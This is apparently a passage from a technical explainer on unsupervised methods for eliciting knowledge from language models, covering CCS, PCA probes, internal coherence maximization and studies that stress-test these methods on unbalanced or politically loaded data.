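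In a subtler test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't include her answer to the question. Almost half the probes gave Alice's wrong answer when the question was about a company, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

CCS's predictions were also similar to those of principal component analysis (PCA), which doesn't use the consistency condition. PCA finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. The similarity suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. That feature may be truth for a simple set of questions but not for others.

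### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a more demanding kind of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. Its score is

score = α × Σ log P(label | its question and all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

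Two labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. Without the rule against contradictions, labeling every answer correct could score highly, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

If the model predicts each of four labels with a probability of 0.9, the log probabilities sum to −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and each has a probability of 0.5, the sum is −2.77. Wen and colleagues usually started with α = 50, which turns these sums into −21 and −139. A single contradiction barely changes a score of this size, which helps explain why the algorithm also has to repair contradictions directly.

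The search usually begins with eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

For large datasets, a faster version relabels the examples in groups called folds:

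1. Have the pretrained model label every example.
2. Where labels contradict each other, keep the most confident one and change the others to fit.
3. Split the examples into folds at random, keeping related examples together.
4. For each fold, train a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds, use it to relabel this fold, and repair contradictions again.
5. Merge the new labels, train the model on them, and return to step 3.

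This is a form of self-training without a confidence threshold. In ordinary self-training, a model can memorize a wrong label and then repeat it. Here, the copy that relabels an example has just trained on other examples, so an isolated mistake is likely to disappear. But this separation is complete only in the first round, because later rounds start from a model that has trained on all the labels.

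Mistakes shared by many similar examples are harder to remove. Suppose the model initially labels all 100 seminar pages in a collection as course pages, and the algorithm uses ten folds. Each copy of the model then trains on about 90 mislabeled seminar pages before it relabels the remaining ten, so it will probably repeat the mistake.

ICM did much better than CCS in Wen and colleagues' tests with Llama models. The table shows accuracy (%). In the last column, the labels for chatbot responses are individual people's opinions, and the rest are true labels.

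| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | True or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the better chatbot response | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | not reported | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

People guessed the bloggers' gender correctly only about 60% of the time, so ICM had drawn out an ability the model would not have learned well from human labels.

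The errors in ICM's labels also did less harm than the same number of random errors when the researchers used the labels as prompt examples. This is surprising, because student models usually correct random errors more easily than systematic ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task.

They also used the fold-based version to label 5,000 pairs of responses with a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a chatbot. Another Anthropic reward model, rather than people, judged the results. The chatbot scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, with better scores on chat and safety and worse scores on mathematics and coding. In a direct test of the Sonnet reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one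 trained on ICM's labels.

ICM can find only concepts that the model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems, defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

### Why predictable labels might be correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain such results as regularization, which means penalizing complicated solutions so that a model doesn't simply memorize its training labels. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

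coherence = log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer | first) + …

with all probabilities taken from the pretrained model. This equals the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, and minus the coherence is the number of bits needed to describe the set.

Suppose a model predicts which sauces a person eats with burgers and with fries. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise for both and splits the other 0.7 equally among four combinations, which pair mustard or another sauce on the burger with ketchup or another sauce on the fries. Mayonnaise is the least likely answer to each question separately, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.35 for each alternative. But mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers, because it takes 1.74 bits to describe and each of the other combinations takes 2.51.

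If some true labels are available, the learner chooses the answers with the highest accuracy on those labels minus a penalty:

penalty = √[ (2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N) ]

Here N is the number of true labels and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The penalty is the most that accuracy on all questions can differ from accuracy on the labeled ones. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, it is 0.23 for answers that take 50 bits and 0.45 for answers that take 200, so the guarantee is much stronger for the more coherent answers.

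Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, the one with the best worst-case guarantee uses the probabilities closest to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that process. In Balcan and Blum's terms, the pretrained model provides the belief about which rules are plausible, and labels are used to choose among the rules that fit that belief.

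The argument assumes that the order of the answers does not affect their total probability, which is only approximately true of real language models. It also assumes that the pretrained model is close to the truth, but a misconception common in its training text could make false answers more coherent than true ones. The theorem requires some true labels, whereas ICM uses none, and Qiu and colleagues only conjecture about when coherence alone would give the same result. ICM also predicts each label from all the others instead of only from earlier ones, so it is similar to their method but not an exact instance of it.

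### Harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard tests overstate how well label-free methods work. In those tests, truth is usually the most prominent feature, about half the labels are "true", and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting, in which a model's labels from one round serve as examples in the prompt for the next. They did not test ICM, but bootstrapped prompting had produced similarly accurate labels with less compute.

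They also tested two possible remedies. One added labels from an easy task (judging which of two numbers is larger). The other combined up to 256 probes into an ensemble, in the hope that some would track the truth.

To add a prominent feature, the researchers wrote prompts in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Only ensembles of PCA probes avoided this, and they failed on a similar test with online comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*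 (2024) proposes a different way to normalize activations so that probes ignore such features, but the method made no appreciable difference when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the professor problem.

To test the effect of unbalanced data, they used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. They measured the probability that a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one; guessing would give 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on the easy number task exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics problems, however, CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, but clearly worse when every solution was right.

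To test the methods on questions without a factual answer, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that came from within the mathematics solutions. The share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike and approaches 100% if it is confident only about mathematics. It stayed below 60% for every method, including the ensembles and those that used easy labels, even though some methods ranked correct mathematics solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), explains that some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, while bootstrapped prompting marked every liberal opinion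 as correct.

Even these results slightly overstate how well the label-free probes perform, because Canavan and colleagues used true labels to decide whether a high score meant "true" or "false". Someone without labels would need another way to decide.
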